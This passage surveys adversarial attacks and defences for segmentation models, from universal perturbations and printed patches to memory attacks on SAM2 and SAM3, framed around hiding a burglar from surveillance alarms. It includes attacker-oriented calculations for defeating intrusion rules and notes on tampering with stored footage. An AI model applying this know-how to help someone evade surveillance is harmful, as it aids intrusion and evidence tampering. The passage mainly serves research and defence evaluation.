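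Later researchers had more success. In *Semantically Stealthy Adversarial Attacks against Segmentation Models*, Chen, Wang and Crandall (2021) transferred attacks between two versions of the network DeepLabV3+ and hid people with success rates of 85% and 89%. The two versions share much of their design and were trained on the same images, so this is an easier test than transferring attacks from FCN-8s to PSPNet. *SegTrans* (2025) is entirely about making attacks on segmentation transfer.

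Transfer now also works between some of the newest models. SAM3 is a general segmentation model that finds whatever object a user names in words. *Universal Concept Disruption for SAM3 Image Segmentation* (2026) computed one perturbation on SAM3, and it transferred strongly to the successor, SAM3.1, and from still images to video. *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* (2026) reduced the average IoU on one image collection from 78.42% to 3.96%, and its attack also carried over to other models in the SAM family. These attacks break the mask instead of imposing a chosen one, but the distinction matters less for such a model, because the scene appears empty if a site asks it to find "person" and it finds nothing.

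Keeping a model's parameters secret may not prevent white-box attacks. Kalbo and colleagues warn that someone who can observe the model's inputs and outputs may be able to learn the model from them.

### Faster and stronger attacks

A universal pattern isn't adapted to each frame, and calculating a separate perturbation for each frame is too slow for live video. Chen and colleagues solved both problems by training a second neural network, a generator, to produce a perturbation for each frame in a single pass. With changes of at most ten grey levels, a generator 4% the size of the attacked network relabelled 74.7% of person and rider pixels on Cityscapes and kept the labels of 91.4% of the rest. That would leave 759 of the intruder's pixels, enough to trigger the alarm. A generator twice the size of the attacked network relabelled 96%, which would leave about 110.

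The same method can make the software detect people who aren't there. When Chen and colleagues tried to insert a person's outline, the small generator succeeded on 91.3% of the pixels. At that rate, a fake outline of 550 pixels would be enough to reach the rule's limit of 500 if it lasted for ten frames.

Other researchers have worked on attacks that make as many pixels as possible wrong, mainly to measure how weak a model is. The standard method, which Metzen and colleagues used, is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats small gradient steps and clips the result. Much of PGD's computation is wasted on a mask because cross-entropy keeps growing as a wrong pixel becomes more wrong, so pixels that the attack has already flipped dominate the calculation while others stay correct.

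Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *SegPGD*, split the loss into a part for pixels that are still correct and a part for those already wrong:

*L* = (1 − *λ*) · *L*(correct) + *λ* · *L*(wrong), with *λ* = (*t* − 1) / 2*T*

In the first of *T* steps, *λ* is zero and only the correctly classified pixels count. With *T* = 20, *λ* reaches 0.475 in the last step, so both groups count almost equally. The weight on the misclassified pixels has to rise because some would otherwise become correctly classified again.

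*TsallisPGD* (Matyasko, Lou and colleagues, 2026) controls the emphasis more finely by multiplying each pixel's influence by *p*^(1−*q*), where *p* is the probability that the model still gives to the correct label. At *q* = −1, a pixel with *p* = 0.9 gets a factor of 0.81 and a pixel with *p* = 0.1 gets a factor of 0.01, so the attack concentrates on pixels the model confidently labels correctly. During the attack, *q* rises from −2 to 1, where every pixel's factor is 1 and the loss is ordinary cross-entropy.

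This attack cut the share of pixels that a normally trained PSPNet labelled correctly on Cityscapes from 95.3% to 0.0%, with changes of a single grey level. It is far stronger than the attack by Metzen and colleagues because it is optimised for each image over 300 steps and any wrong label counts as success. It is too slow for a live camera, but someone with access to stored footage could alter it before the police run a search.

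### Training models to resist

The main defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack the model as it trains and teach it the correct labels for the attacked images. For segmentation, early results were misleading because the test attacks stopped too soon. Gu and colleagues trained a PSPNet on Cityscapes against three-step PGD, then attacked it with changes of up to eight grey levels. The mean IoU was 28.8% after 10 attack steps, which looks like partial protection, but fell to 4.0% after 100. Training against three steps of SegPGD instead raised the 100-step figure to 13.0%, and seven steps raised it to 23.1%.

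Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, combined several attacks and kept the worst result for the model. Under these attacks, a model trained with DDC-AT, an earlier adversarial training method, classified 0.0% of pixels correctly at eight grey levels on PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday photographs. Their own method starts adversarial training from an image classifier already trained to resist attacks. The resulting model classified 71.7% of pixels correctly under the same attacks. On normal images it scored 92.7%, compared with 93.4% for a model without the defence.

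For surveillance, 71.7% overstates the model's robustness, because large areas of background can dominate the score. The mean IoU, which gives each class the same weight, fell from 75.9% to 34.6%. At twelve grey levels only 28.1% of pixels were correct, so the ten levels that Metzen and colleagues used lie in the range where protection drops steeply. However, a universal pattern is weaker than an attack computed for each image, so a robust model might score much higher than this against one.

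The defence has at least held up against newer attacks. In 2026 Matyasko and colleagues attacked a model trained with this method, and it still labelled 72.8% of pixels correctly when pixel values were changed by up to eight grey levels, almost the same as three years earlier. Most models have no such training. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) tested 76 segmentation models with PGD, SegPGD and a related attack, and found that changes of up to eight grey levels made almost all of them fail completely. Models had become more accurate over the years, but their resistance to attack had not improved as much.

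Work on the defence continues. Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness*, train against an attack that starts with pixels the model labels with low confidence and spreads to those with higher confidence, disrupting the context that the model relies on. Others aim for certificates, which are mathematical guarantees that no perturbation below a given size can change a label. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) notes that segmentation's huge number of outputs complicates such guarantees, and that researchers have studied its robustness far less than that of image classification.

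### Checking whether the mask makes sense

A site can also check the model's output for signs of an attack without changing the model. Xiao and colleagues cut two random overlapping patches from an image, ran the segmentation model on each, and compared the labels in the overlap. The labels agree well on a normal image but often don't on an attacked one, because cropping removes surroundings that the perturbation depends on.

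The check separated normal from attacked Cityscapes images almost perfectly, with an AUC of 100% when it used five or more pairs of patches. The AUC stayed close to 100% even when the attacker had full knowledge of the check and optimised the attack over the whole image and a set of random patches together. A simpler check, which blurred the image and looked for changes in the mask, failed against an attacker with full knowledge of it, with an AUC as low as 0% in some tests.

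These results date from 2018, and the two attacks tested are older than SegPGD and its successors. A universal pattern may also be harder to detect. Its local structure resembles the target, so a small patch might contain enough of it to produce the same false labels every time. The amount of computation is another obstacle. Five pairs of 512 × 512 patches contain 2.8 times as many pixels as a 720p frame, and 50 pairs contain 28 times as many, so a site might check one frame a second instead of all 30. That would still mean 86,400 checks a day for each camera, and a test with 500 images is too small to show whether the false-alarm rate is low enough.

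Another possible check comes from *Perceptual Consistency in Video Segmentation* (Zhang, Borse and colleagues, 2021), which matches pixels that look alike in two nearby video frames and measures whether the mask gives them the same label. The paper uses this to assess the quality of masks and does not test it against attacks. It might expose an attack with a static target when a hidden burglar walks from the wall to the gate, because the same coat would be labelled "wall" in one frame and "gate" a moment later. In a yard where everything behind the burglar is "ground", the labels would agree and the check would miss the attack.

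Ordinary background subtraction may detect an intruder that the segmentation model misses. Suppose it uses a threshold of 30 grey levels. When the attacker switches on a pattern that changes each pixel by at most ten levels, no pixel of the empty yard crosses the threshold. Once the stored background includes the pattern, subtracting it from the frame cancels the pattern out. A burglar in a coat 60 levels brighter than the ground still appears in the resulting mask, while the segmentation model labels the same pixels as ground.

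A site could raise an alert whenever the two methods disagree about a person-sized region, though shadows and headlights would also cause disagreements. Systems that use the semantic model to correct the background mask lose this protection, because fooling the model also erases the burglar from the combined mask.

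## Printed patches against segmentation

The universal perturbation of Metzen and colleagues alters every pixel of the frame, so the attacker needs access to the video stream. Someone without that access can still hang a poster with an adversarial patch in front of the camera. To hide an intruder, the patch would have to change the labels of the pixels showing the intruder, away from the poster. Researchers have achieved this in digital images, but the printed patches they have tested were weaker and mostly affected the area around them.

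### Influence at a distance

A grey area in a photograph could be road, wall or sky, and a segmentation model uses the rest of the picture to label it. In *IPatch*, Mirsky (2021) gives the example of a boat, which a model identifies with more confidence when there is water nearby. A pattern that imitates this kind of context might therefore cause the model to mislabel a distant part of the picture. Mirsky calls such a pattern a remote adversarial patch.

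The attacker chooses a small target region in the picture and the class that the model should report there, then searches for the patch *P* that minimises

E[ *D*( *f*(*A*(*x*, *P*, *l*, *s*)) ⊙ *m*, *t* ) ]

Here *A* pastes the patch into image *x* at position *l* and size *s*, and *f* outputs a probability for every class at every pixel. Multiplying by *m* sets everything except the chosen class in the target region to zero, so the attack ignores the rest of the mask. The desired output *t* is a probability of 1 throughout that region. *D* measures the gap between the actual and desired outputs. In busy street scenes, Mirsky got the best results with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

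E stands for an average over many images, positions and sizes, which makes the patch less dependent on exact placement. A pattern that reduces the gap from 0.9 to 0.1 at one position but has no effect at nine others has an average gap of 0.82. The optimisation would instead select a pattern that reduces the gap to 0.5 at all ten positions, because its average is lower.

Averaging over a wide range of positions from the start can prevent the optimisation from making progress, so Mirsky widened the range gradually. The patch first has to work near one position, and the permitted distance from that position grows by one pixel each time the patch succeeds or a time limit expires. Mirsky tested this on 70,000 street images with a patch meant to make the model detect a tree in the centre of the picture. The gradual method reached the full range of 500 pixels after an hour, and soon afterwards its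 success rate was 35% ahead of a patch trained on the full range from the beginning.

### What the remote patch achieved

Mirsky trained 37 segmentation models on CamVid street scenes by combining five architectures with eight encoders, the part of a network that condenses the image into features. An attack counted as successful if the model assigned the chosen class to at least 80% of the target. The success rate, averaged over the four classes that worked best, was as high as 93%, depending on the model. This figure appears to come from a comparison in which Mirsky spent three minutes computing a separate patch for each of ten images.

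In more detailed tests on one model, patches had to be at least 60 to 75 pixels wide, or about 2% to 3% of the picture, to work on a single image. They remained highly effective up to about 62% of the maximum tested distance from the target. The region Mirsky wanted to change measured 20 × 20 pixels, or 0.23% of the picture, comparable to the 0.3% that the intruder covers in the earlier alarm example. Common classes such as road and pavement were easier to impose than cars, which would suit a burglar, who wants to be labelled as ground.

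Patches for "building" that had to work on new images, at varying positions and sizes, had a success rate of 25%, compared with 65% for patches made for single images. Patches for "car" did not work on new images at all.

The patches worked even less well on models they were not computed for. Mirsky took patches computed on one model and tried them on the other 36. The paper's introduction gives a success rate of up to 25.3%, while its results section gives a range of 11% to 37%. Mirsky argues that a car's camera takes at least 30 frames a second, so such a patch is likely to succeed on some of them as the car passes. Occasional success helps a burglar less, because the intrusion rule in the earlier example needs the burglar to be detected in only ten frames in a row. If the patch hid the burglar in a random 37% of frames, the alarm would still sound after an average of 11 seconds at 25 frames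 a second.

### Colours that no printer can produce

The abstract of the journal version of *IPatch* (2023) adds that Mirsky made the patches "without pixel clipping". Clipping resets any pixel value outside the permitted range, usually 0 to 255, to the nearest limit. Mirsky acknowledges that realistic patches need this step, but left it out to study how far a patch's influence can reach.

Without clipping, a patch pixel can be much brighter than white or darker than black. The first layer of a network multiplies pixel values by weights and adds the products, so a value of 2,550 contributes ten times as much as white, which is 255. If every pixel in a 60 × 60 patch were that bright, the patch would contribute as much to those sums as 36,000 white pixels, which would fill a fifth of a CamVid picture.

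No ink can reproduce such values. Pixels of 300 and 3,000 would both print as white, so any difference between them that the attack relied on would disappear. Ordinary digital video has the same limits, so even an attacker with access to the stream could not send the patch as computed. They would have to change the pixel values inside the analysis software just before the model processes them, and someone with that much control could probably alter the finished mask instead.

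The 93% is therefore evidence that distant pixels can change a label in these networks, but it is little evidence of what a poster can do. Mirsky suggested that future work combine gradual training with clipping.

### Patches within the limits

Rossolini, Nesti and colleagues (2022), in *On the Real-World Adversarial Robustness of Real-Time Semantic Segmentation Models*, clipped their patches and penalised colours that are hard to print. They attacked ICNet, BiSeNet and DDRNet, three networks fast enough for driving. In digital tests on Cityscapes, a patch covering 8.6% of the image reduced ICNet's mean IoU outside the patch to 43%, compared with 75% for a random pattern of the same size. A patch with a quarter of that area reduced it from 76% to 62%.

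For those results, any wrong label counted. Rossolini and colleagues also tried Metzen and colleagues' dynamic target, with pedestrians as the class to remove. They used both patches made for a single image and universal patches meant for all images.

| Network | Pedestrian IoU, patches for one image | Pedestrian IoU, universal patches | Least left of a 3,000-pixel intruder: one image / universal |
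|---|---|---|---|
| ICNet | 48% → 19% | 76% → 73% | 570 / 2,190 pixels |
| BiSeNet | 56% → 30% | 85% → 70% | 900 / 2,100 pixels |
| DDRNet | 65% → 26% | 89% → 88% | 780 / 2,640 pixels |

The last column follows from the definition of IoU, which cannot exceed the share of true pedestrian pixels that the model still labels correctly. At an IoU of 70%, the model still labels at least 70% of those pixels correctly. On these averages, every attack in the table would leave more than the 500 pedestrian pixels needed to set off the alarm, although single-image patches would come close to that threshold on ICNet and would probably prevent the alarm on some images.

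The researchers then printed a patch as a poster one metre by two and filmed it from a car driving towards it. They had computed the patch for ICNet from 1,000 images of their own city. The poster changed the labels over a significant area, which grew as the car approached. It did not affect parts of the picture far from the poster, so a burglar who relied on one would have to stay close to it.

In *On the Feasibility and Generality of Patch-Based Adversarial Attacks on Semantic Segmentation*, Kontár and Horváth (2022) instead attached a printed patch to the object whose label they wanted to change. They trained a small network on computer-generated scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders, then computed a patch to make the network label a cylinder as a cube. It did so when they stuck the printed patch on a real cylinder. They give one example and no success rate for the printed patch, so the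 experiment shows only that the effect is possible with simple objects and a small network.

For people, the equivalent would be a pattern on clothing. In *Fashion-Guided Adversarial Attack on Person Segmentation* (2021), Treu and colleagues tried to make segmentation networks miss the wearer by using textures based on fashion images. They overlaid the textures digitally on clothing in photographs, which avoids the folds, shadows and changes of angle that would distort a pattern on real cloth.

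### How many masks can a patch produce?

A patch can have a large effect without giving the attacker much control. In one of Kontár and Horváth's digital tests, a patch of 2 × 2 pixels changed the labels of 7,461 pixels. They argued that no small patch can produce every possible mask over an area that large.

Cityscapes has 19 classes, so *N* pixels have 19ᴺ possible masks. A typical network divides its possible inputs into regions, and its calculation is linear within each one. Kontár and Horváth assume that each region yields at most one mask. For a 2 × 2 patch and the network DeepLabV3, they calculate an upper limit of 10⁵⁸⁴ regions. Since 19⁴⁵⁷ is larger than that, the patch can't fully control more than 456 pixels, roughly a 21 × 21 square.

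Simply counting the possible patches gives a much lower limit. A 2 × 2 colour patch has 12 values with 256 levels each, so there are 256¹², or about 10²⁹, different patches. They can produce at most that many masks on a given picture, enough to fully control 22 pixels.

But a burglar doesn't need full control, because one segmentation mask that omits the burglar is enough. Kontár and Horváth point out that their argument doesn't rule out hiding a person. The limits it shows apply mainly to an attacker who wants to draw a detailed false scene.

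### Why attention may spread the effect

A convolutional network combines each position with its neighbours, so a patch's influence spreads outwards from layer to layer. Vision transformers have a more direct route. *STRAP-ViT* (2026), which is about defending image classifiers, describes how a transformer cuts the image into squares, often 16 × 16 pixels, and turns each into a list of numbers called a token. The tokens then exchange information through attention, with the weights

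*A* = softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*)

*Q* contains a "query" for each token and *K* contains a "key" for each token. Each query and key is a list of *d* numbers. The product of *Q* and *K* scores how well each query matches each key. The softmax function converts one token's scores into positive weights that add up to 1. These weights determine how much information the token takes from each of the others, however far away they are in the picture.

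An attacker can therefore design a patch whose key matches nearly every query. If an image has 100 tokens with equal scores, each contributes 1% to every other token. If the patch raises its own token's score by 5, that token's contribution to every other token rises to e⁵ / (e⁵ + 99), or 60%.

Evidence is mixed on whether this makes segmentation transformers more vulnerable. In *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, Shekhar, Devkota and colleagues (2025) placed patches in the centre of Cityscapes images, covering 1.9% of each image. In their example images, patches against convolutional networks mainly affected nearby labels, while a patch against the transformer SegFormer turned distant sky and trees into buildings. They did not measure this difference across the whole dataset. SegFormer's mean IoU fell from 81% to 45%, but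 the mean IoU of the convolutional network BiSeNetV2 fell about as much, from 68% to 30%.

*TAPDreamer* (2026) measured the spread directly in world action models, which robots use to predict a scene and choose actions. Its optimised patch changed the model's internal representation far outside the area the patch covered. Restoring the attention layer to its normal state strongly suppressed the distant changes. This supports the proposed mechanism, but the models do not produce segmentation masks.

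Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, placed decals on simulated vehicles seen from the air and found a much smaller effect away from the decal. On SegFormer, their printable universal decal removed 11.1% of the vehicle's pixels underneath it and only 1.9% elsewhere. They also attacked two networks that share a decoder, one built on convolutions and the other on attention within small windows. The attention-based network was harder to fool. The attack's success rate on it was about 6 percentage points above an ordinary decal's, compared with 15 on the convolutional network. Windowed attention limits which tokens can exchange information in each layer, so this result may not apply to transformers without windows.

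### From one model to another

An attacker who doesn't know which model a site uses needs a patch that transfers between models. Shekhar and colleagues tested patches for seven networks against all seven and found almost no transfer. A patch for the small version of PIDNet, for example, lowered that network's mean IoU from 87% to 78%, but left the large version at 90%. The same patches worked well on new images, so the attacks depended much more on the model than on the scene.

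Aggarwal, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *OmniPatch*, improved on this by optimising one patch against both a transformer, SegFormer, and a convolutional network, the small PIDNet. They first attack SegFormer alone, then add PIDNet. The two networks' gradients often push the same patch pixel in opposite directions and would cancel out, so the method rewards changes that both gradients support. It also places the patch where SegFormer is least certain of its labels, usually around poles.

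Aggarwal and colleagues tested the patch on four networks they had not used to compute it, and mean IoU fell by 10% to 17% of its original value. On the large PIDNet, it fell from 90% to 75%. This is a clear advance in transfer, but a loss of that size, spread over 19 classes, doesn't mean that a person disappears from the network's output. The tests were digital, and the researchers say physical ones are still needed.

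### Decals in measured colours

Shrestha and colleagues addressed the printing problem that Mirsky had set aside. They printed a chart of 216 colours, scanned it, and found that the colours were on average 46% less vivid than requested. They then computed decals using only colours that the printer could reproduce. These decals worked better than decals in ordinary digital colours against three of six conventional segmentation networks, but worse against a model that finds objects from a written description. Limited colour range alone may therefore not explain why printed patches perform poorly.

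The decal was much more effective at short range. In simulated views from almost directly above, it reduced the IoU of SegFormer's vehicle mask to below 50% in 69% of cases from 19 to 30 metres, but in under 4% from 50 to 63 metres. A mask below 50% IoU could still contain enough pixels to trigger an alarm.

The physical test used printed decals on two die-cast model vehicles, photographed at distances scaled to match the simulation. Within the simulated range, none of the 21 attacks on a detector succeeded. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be as high as 13.3% at 95% confidence, so the test does not rule out the 12.1% the simulation predicted. The test could not cover the masks, because even without a decal the segmentation model located the vehicle well enough in only 5 of 24 photographs.

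### What changes when the camera stays still

Neither these tests from 2025 and 2026 nor the earlier tests with a poster and a cylinder used a fixed surveillance camera. A fixed view could make the attack easier, because the patch wouldn't have to work on every street in a city.

Shrestha and colleagues measured how much that requirement costs the attacker. They took 24 simulated views and compared the universal decal with decals computed for each view separately:

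| Decal on SegFormer | Vehicle pixels removed outside the decal |
|---|---|
| Universal, printable colours | 3.0% |
| Universal, any colours | 6.5% |
| Made for one view, printable colours | 26.2% |
| Made for one view, any colours | 47.0% |

The need for a decal to work on every view limited its distant effect far more than the choice of colours did. The single-view figures are upper limits, because the researchers tested each decal on the same picture they had used to compute it and did not simulate printing variations.

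Rossolini and colleagues found a similar advantage in a driving simulator, where they could calculate exactly how each billboard would appear to the camera. In one street with two billboards, a patch made for that geometry reduced BiSeNet's mean IoU to 23%. A patch made with random positions and sizes reduced it only to 37%, just below the 39% for a random pattern. In the other two streets, the methods differed by one percentage point.

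A burglar could measure the camera's view of a wall in the same way and compute a poster for it. The burglar would move, and the light and weather would change, so the task is harder than attacking one picture but easier than attacking a whole city. The published results don't show which it resembles more. A new poster would also be visible to anyone watching the video, and background subtraction would mark it as foreground until the software added it to the stored background.

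### Detecting the patch

Strong patches tend to produce unusually large values inside the network. Rossolini and colleagues add up the values that exceed their normal range at one layer and flag the frame if the total is too high. This check adds little processing time. In the video of the printed poster, the check flagged two frames taken near the poster but missed the earlier ones, in which the poster had changed less than 15% of the labels.

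That is a serious gap for surveillance, because hiding the intruder requires changing only 0.3% of the labels. An attacker who knows about the check can also limit the large values while computing the patch. In the researchers' tests, this made patches harder to detect but also weaker, so the check still restricts the damage. The researchers suggest accepting false alerts on 1% of clean images to make the check sensitive enough for printed patches. At 30 frames a second, each camera would then raise 18 false alerts a minute.

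### A guarantee from hiding parts of the picture

*Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues, 2022) presents Demasked Smoothing, a defence with a mathematical guarantee against every patch up to a chosen size. The method hides parts of the image, uses another network to reconstruct them, and segments the result. It works with any segmentation model without retraining.

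In detection mode, the software makes several versions of the frame and hides a different vertical strip in each. The strips overlap enough that at least one covers the whole patch, wherever it is. For a patch up to 100 pixels wide in a picture 1,280 pixels wide, 12 strips of 200 pixels are enough if each starts 101 pixels to the right of the last. The software accepts a pixel's label only if the label is the same in the original frame and all the reconstructed versions. Otherwise, it raises an alert for that pixel.

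The guarantee is that an attacker can't change a pixel's label unnoticed if every version of the frame would give that pixel the same label without a patch. Suppose that label is "person". When someone adds a patch, the version that hides the patch is identical to the same version of the clean frame, so it still gives "person". If the patch changes the label to "ground" in the frame with nothing hidden, the two labels disagree and the software raises an alert.

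Recovery mode is meant to output the correct label despite the patch. Each version of the picture shows only some of its strips, and the versions vote on the label of every pixel. A patch can affect at most two of the five versions. If all five would vote for the correct label on the clean image, at least three still do when the patch is present, so the label stays the same.

Yatsura and colleagues tested both modes on ADE20K, a dataset of varied scenes with 150 classes. With their best model, detection mode guaranteed correct labels for 63% of pixels against patches covering 1% of the image. Recovery mode guaranteed 46% against patches covering 0.5%. Detection left the model's normal output unchanged, at a mean IoU of 53%, but raised false alerts on 20% of pixels in clean images. Recovery avoided those alerts but reduced the mean IoU to 25%, because each version of the image hides most of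 the scene.

The guarantee is weakest for small objects, which include most people on surveillance cameras. A strip wide enough to hide the patch can also hide a whole person, and the reconstruction will probably fill the gap with ground. The versions then disagree about the person's pixels even without an attack, so the guarantee doesn't cover those pixels. If the intruder stands directly above or below the poster in the picture, every version that hides the poster may also hide the intruder. The software could then label the intruder's pixels "ground" in every version and raise no alert.

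The false alerts are also far too numerous for an intrusion rule. On a 720p frame, 20% of pixels is about 184,000, while the rule in the earlier example needs only 500. Detection mode is roughly 108 times too slow for video at 30 frames a second, since processing the 2,000 test images took about two hours on five graphics processors, or 3.6 seconds per image.

With a fixed camera, the software might reduce both problems by filling the hidden strips from a stored picture of the empty scene instead of using a reconstruction network. Yatsura and colleagues did not test this. The picture would have to be taken before the poster went up, or the software would paste the patch back into the versions meant to hide it.

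## Two attacks on SAM2, a general video segmentation model

The attacks on masks described so far target models that label each frame separately. SAM2, which Meta released in 2024, follows one chosen object through a video, using stored information from earlier frames to find it in the next. This memory gave SAM2 some protection against attacks made for its predecessor, SAM, but researchers then designed attacks that also disrupt the memory. Two of these are UAP-SAM2, a universal perturbation that damages the object's mask throughout the video, and BadVSFM, a backdoor that empties the mask when a trigger is in view.

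### How SAM2 follows an object

*SAM 2* (Ravi, Gabeur and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that needs a user or another program to indicate an object with a prompt, which can be a click, a box or a finished mask. SAM2 then produces a mask that separates the object from everything else in the prompted frame and the frames that follow. It doesn't search for people or cars on its own, and its masks don't record what the object is.

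Suppose a detector finds the walker in the fenced yard and passes the box to SAM2 as a prompt. SAM2 then processes each frame in five steps:

1. The image encoder turns the frame into features, which are lists of numbers that describe each part of the picture. It receives only the picture, so the features don't depend on the prompt.
2. Memory attention compares these features with stored memories of the walker and adds information from the memories that match.
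3. The mask decoder combines the result with the prompt, if the frame has one, and outputs a mask. It also predicts whether the walker is in view at all.
4. The memory encoder merges the mask with the frame's features to make a new memory.
5. The memory bank stores the new memory and discards the oldest one if it is full. It keeps memories of prompted frames separately, so if only the first frame had a prompt, its memory stays in the bank for the whole video.

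If the walker goes behind a van and comes out again, the memory of the first frame helps SAM2 find them. But SAM2 also stores its own output, so if it produces a bad mask in one frame, it uses that mask when segmenting the next.

### Surveillance use and a successor

It is unclear how many surveillance products use SAM2, if any. Ravi and colleagues name augmented and virtual reality, robotics, autonomous vehicles and video editing as applications that need this kind of segmentation. SAM2 has some advantages for surveillance, because it processes video as it arrives and Meta released it under a licence that lets companies build it into products. A lighter variant, EdgeTAM, runs at 16 frames a second on an iPhone 15 Pro Max, so similar models could probably run close to a camera.

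SAM2 needs a prompt, which limits what an attack on it can achieve. If a detector supplies the prompt, it has already found the intruder, and the alarm may already have sounded. The attack would then affect whatever relies on the later masks, such as the intruder's track, a measurement of how long they stayed, or a privacy mask over a passer-by.

Meta released SAM2's successor, SAM3, in November 2025. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that searches every frame for whatever the user has named, combined with a tracker that inherits SAM2's architecture. The tracker stores only frames in which the object is clearly present, and the detector's masks periodically replace the tracker's own. SAM3 suits surveillance better than SAM2 because nobody has to point out each new arrival. But even on a data-centre processor, it stays close to real time only with about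 five objects at once, so it would fall behind in a busy station. SAM2 is also still used in research, and new attacks on it and on trackers built from it were published as late as November 2026.

### Why attacks on SAM failed on SAM2

*Vanish into Thin Air* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, October 2025) tested existing attacks on SAM and SAM2, using changes of at most ten grey levels. DarkSAM, a universal perturbation designed for SAM, cut SAM's performance by 98.25% on average across two video collections, but SAM2's by only 22.26%. For a model with a normal IoU of 76%, the first cut would leave about 1% and the second about 59%.

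They attribute the difference to the prompt and the memory. When they computed DarkSAM's noise on the first frame and added it to all the later ones, SAM2 still followed the object, even with pixel changes of up to 32 grey levels. Noise in a single frame in the middle of a video also did little damage, because the memories of clean frames largely compensated for it. But when they also disrupted the memories of earlier frames, the mask of the current frame got noticeably worse. They support these findings with example frames, not success rates, so the evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the difference itself.

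### Three losses

UAP-SAM2 is a single pattern that the attacker adds to every frame, as in the first universal attacks on segmentation. Zhou and colleagues compute it by combining three losses with equal weight.

The first loss is designed to make SAM2 mistake the object for background. SAM2's decoder gives each pixel a score and assigns the pixel to the object if the score is above zero. The attack pushes the scores of object pixels below zero and keeps the scores of background pixels there. Pixels with scores near zero need only a small push.

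The second loss shifts the features that the image encoder produces. It uses cosine similarity, which measures whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two feature vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. The attack makes the altered frame's features less similar to those of the clean frame and more similar to those of frames from other videos. The encoder doesn't receive the user's prompt, so this part of the attack works wherever the user clicks.

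The third loss breaks the agreement between successive frames. If *E* is the image encoder and *δ* is the perturbation, the attack lowers

cos(*E*(*x*ₜ₊₁ + *δ*), *E*(*x*ₜ + *δ*))

Successive frames of a normal video have almost the same features, so memory attention can easily match the walker from one frame to the next. In the earlier attention example, a score of 5 received 60% of the weight when the other 99 scores were 0. If the attack reduces the score of the walker's memory from 5 to 1, that memory's weight falls below 3%.

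The first loss does depend on a prompt, so Zhou and colleagues divide each frame into 256 regions and place a random prompt in each. This keeps the pattern from depending on one particular click.

The damage also grows over time because SAM2 stores the features and masks of attacked frames as new memories. Zhou and colleagues found that as the video went on, the current frame's features became less similar to those of the neighbouring frames and the first frame. They call this an avalanche effect.

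An attack that shrinks the mask gradually would spoil an intruder's track but may be too slow to prevent the alarm. Suppose an intruder covers 3,000 pixels and each new mask loses 10% of the previous one's pixels. After ten frames, 1,046 pixels remain, so the rule from the earlier example, which needs 500 pixels for ten frames in a row, has already raised the alarm. The mask falls below 500 pixels only at the 18th frame.

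### What UAP-SAM2 achieved

Zhou and colleagues tested the attack on clips of 15 frames from 100 videos, with a single click as the prompt. Without an attack, SAM2's IoU averaged more than 76% across their video and image tests. For comparison, they recomputed seven older attacks on SAM2 itself.

| Video collection | IoU of the smallest SAM2 under UAP-SAM2 | Same model under the best older attack | IoU of the smallest SAM2.1 under UAP-SAM2 |
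|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube-VOS | 37.0% | 42.6% | 42.5% |
| DAVIS | 42.5% | 52.3% | 52.1% |
| MOSE | 33.7% | 50.8% | 52.5% |

Much of the damage came from computing the attack on SAM2 instead of SAM. The new method beat the best older one by less than six percentage points on YouTube-VOS, but by 17 on MOSE. SAM2.1, an improved version of the model, was harder to fool on all three collections.

At an IoU of 37%, at least 1,110 of the intruder's 3,000 pixels remain in the mask, enough to trigger the alarm. But the IoU figures are averages, and Zhou and colleagues don't report how much they varied between videos, so SAM2 may have lost the object completely in some of them.

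The paper argues that the attack works better on video than on single images because it disrupts the consistency between frames. Its results support this only in part. For SAM2.1, the average IoU under attack was 49% on video and 39% on single images, so the attack did more damage on single images, where there is no memory of earlier frames to disrupt.

The perturbation transferred to other sizes of SAM2, to other video collections and to SAM2Long, a variant for long videos. These models share most of their design, and Zhou and colleagues do not establish whether the attack would work on other kinds of segmentation model.

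Two general defences, pruning and pre-processing, made SAM2 worse on normal video and hardly changed its performance under attack. Pruning removes some of the model's parameters and is meant to make it less sensitive to small changes. Pre-processing distorts each frame and is meant to destroy the perturbation. Giving SAM2 several clicks instead of one helped slightly.

### Attacking the first memory

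Shen and colleagues found a weakness in UAP-SAM2 and similar attacks. SAM2 gives the user a mask that marks each pixel as object or background, but it gives its memory encoder the underlying scores. Even when the mask is empty, the scores can contain a faint outline of the object. This outline goes into memory and may let the model find the object again later.

Their attack, AUV, therefore targets the memory directly. In the first frame, it makes the stored memory resemble that of a scene with no object. In later frames, it evens out the features after memory attention, so no part of the picture stands out. On DAVIS, AUV reduced SAM3's J&F score, which averages IoU and the accuracy of the mask's outline, from 92.2 to 8.4. A version of UAP-SAM2 recomputed on SAM3 reduced it only to 55.4. AUV also reduced the score of a medium-sized SAM2.1 from 89.0 to 12.1.

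AUV also takes effect sooner. On average, SAM3's score first fell by at least half 5.5% of the way through the video under AUV, and 52.5% of the way through under UAP-SAM2. In a 70-frame clip, those points are frame 4 and frame 37, so only AUV would act early enough to interfere with a rule that needs ten good frames.

SAM3's detector did not prevent the attack. When Shen and colleagues named the objects in words instead of marking them, a combined score for finding and outlining the objects fell from 29.3 to 0.1 on one dataset. Such failures may be easier to cause because SAM3 multiplies each candidate object's score by one overall probability that the named thing is present in the frame. A person with a score of 0.9 in a frame with a presence probability of 0.95 gets 0.86. If an attack lowers the presence probability to 0.1, that person gets 0.09, and the scores of all other candidates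 in the frame fall by the same proportion. *Universal Concept Disruption for SAM3 Image Segmentation* describes an attack on this probability and reports that none of the defences tested, which were combining several prompts, retraining part of the model and filtering its output over time, restored SAM3's performance without drawbacks.

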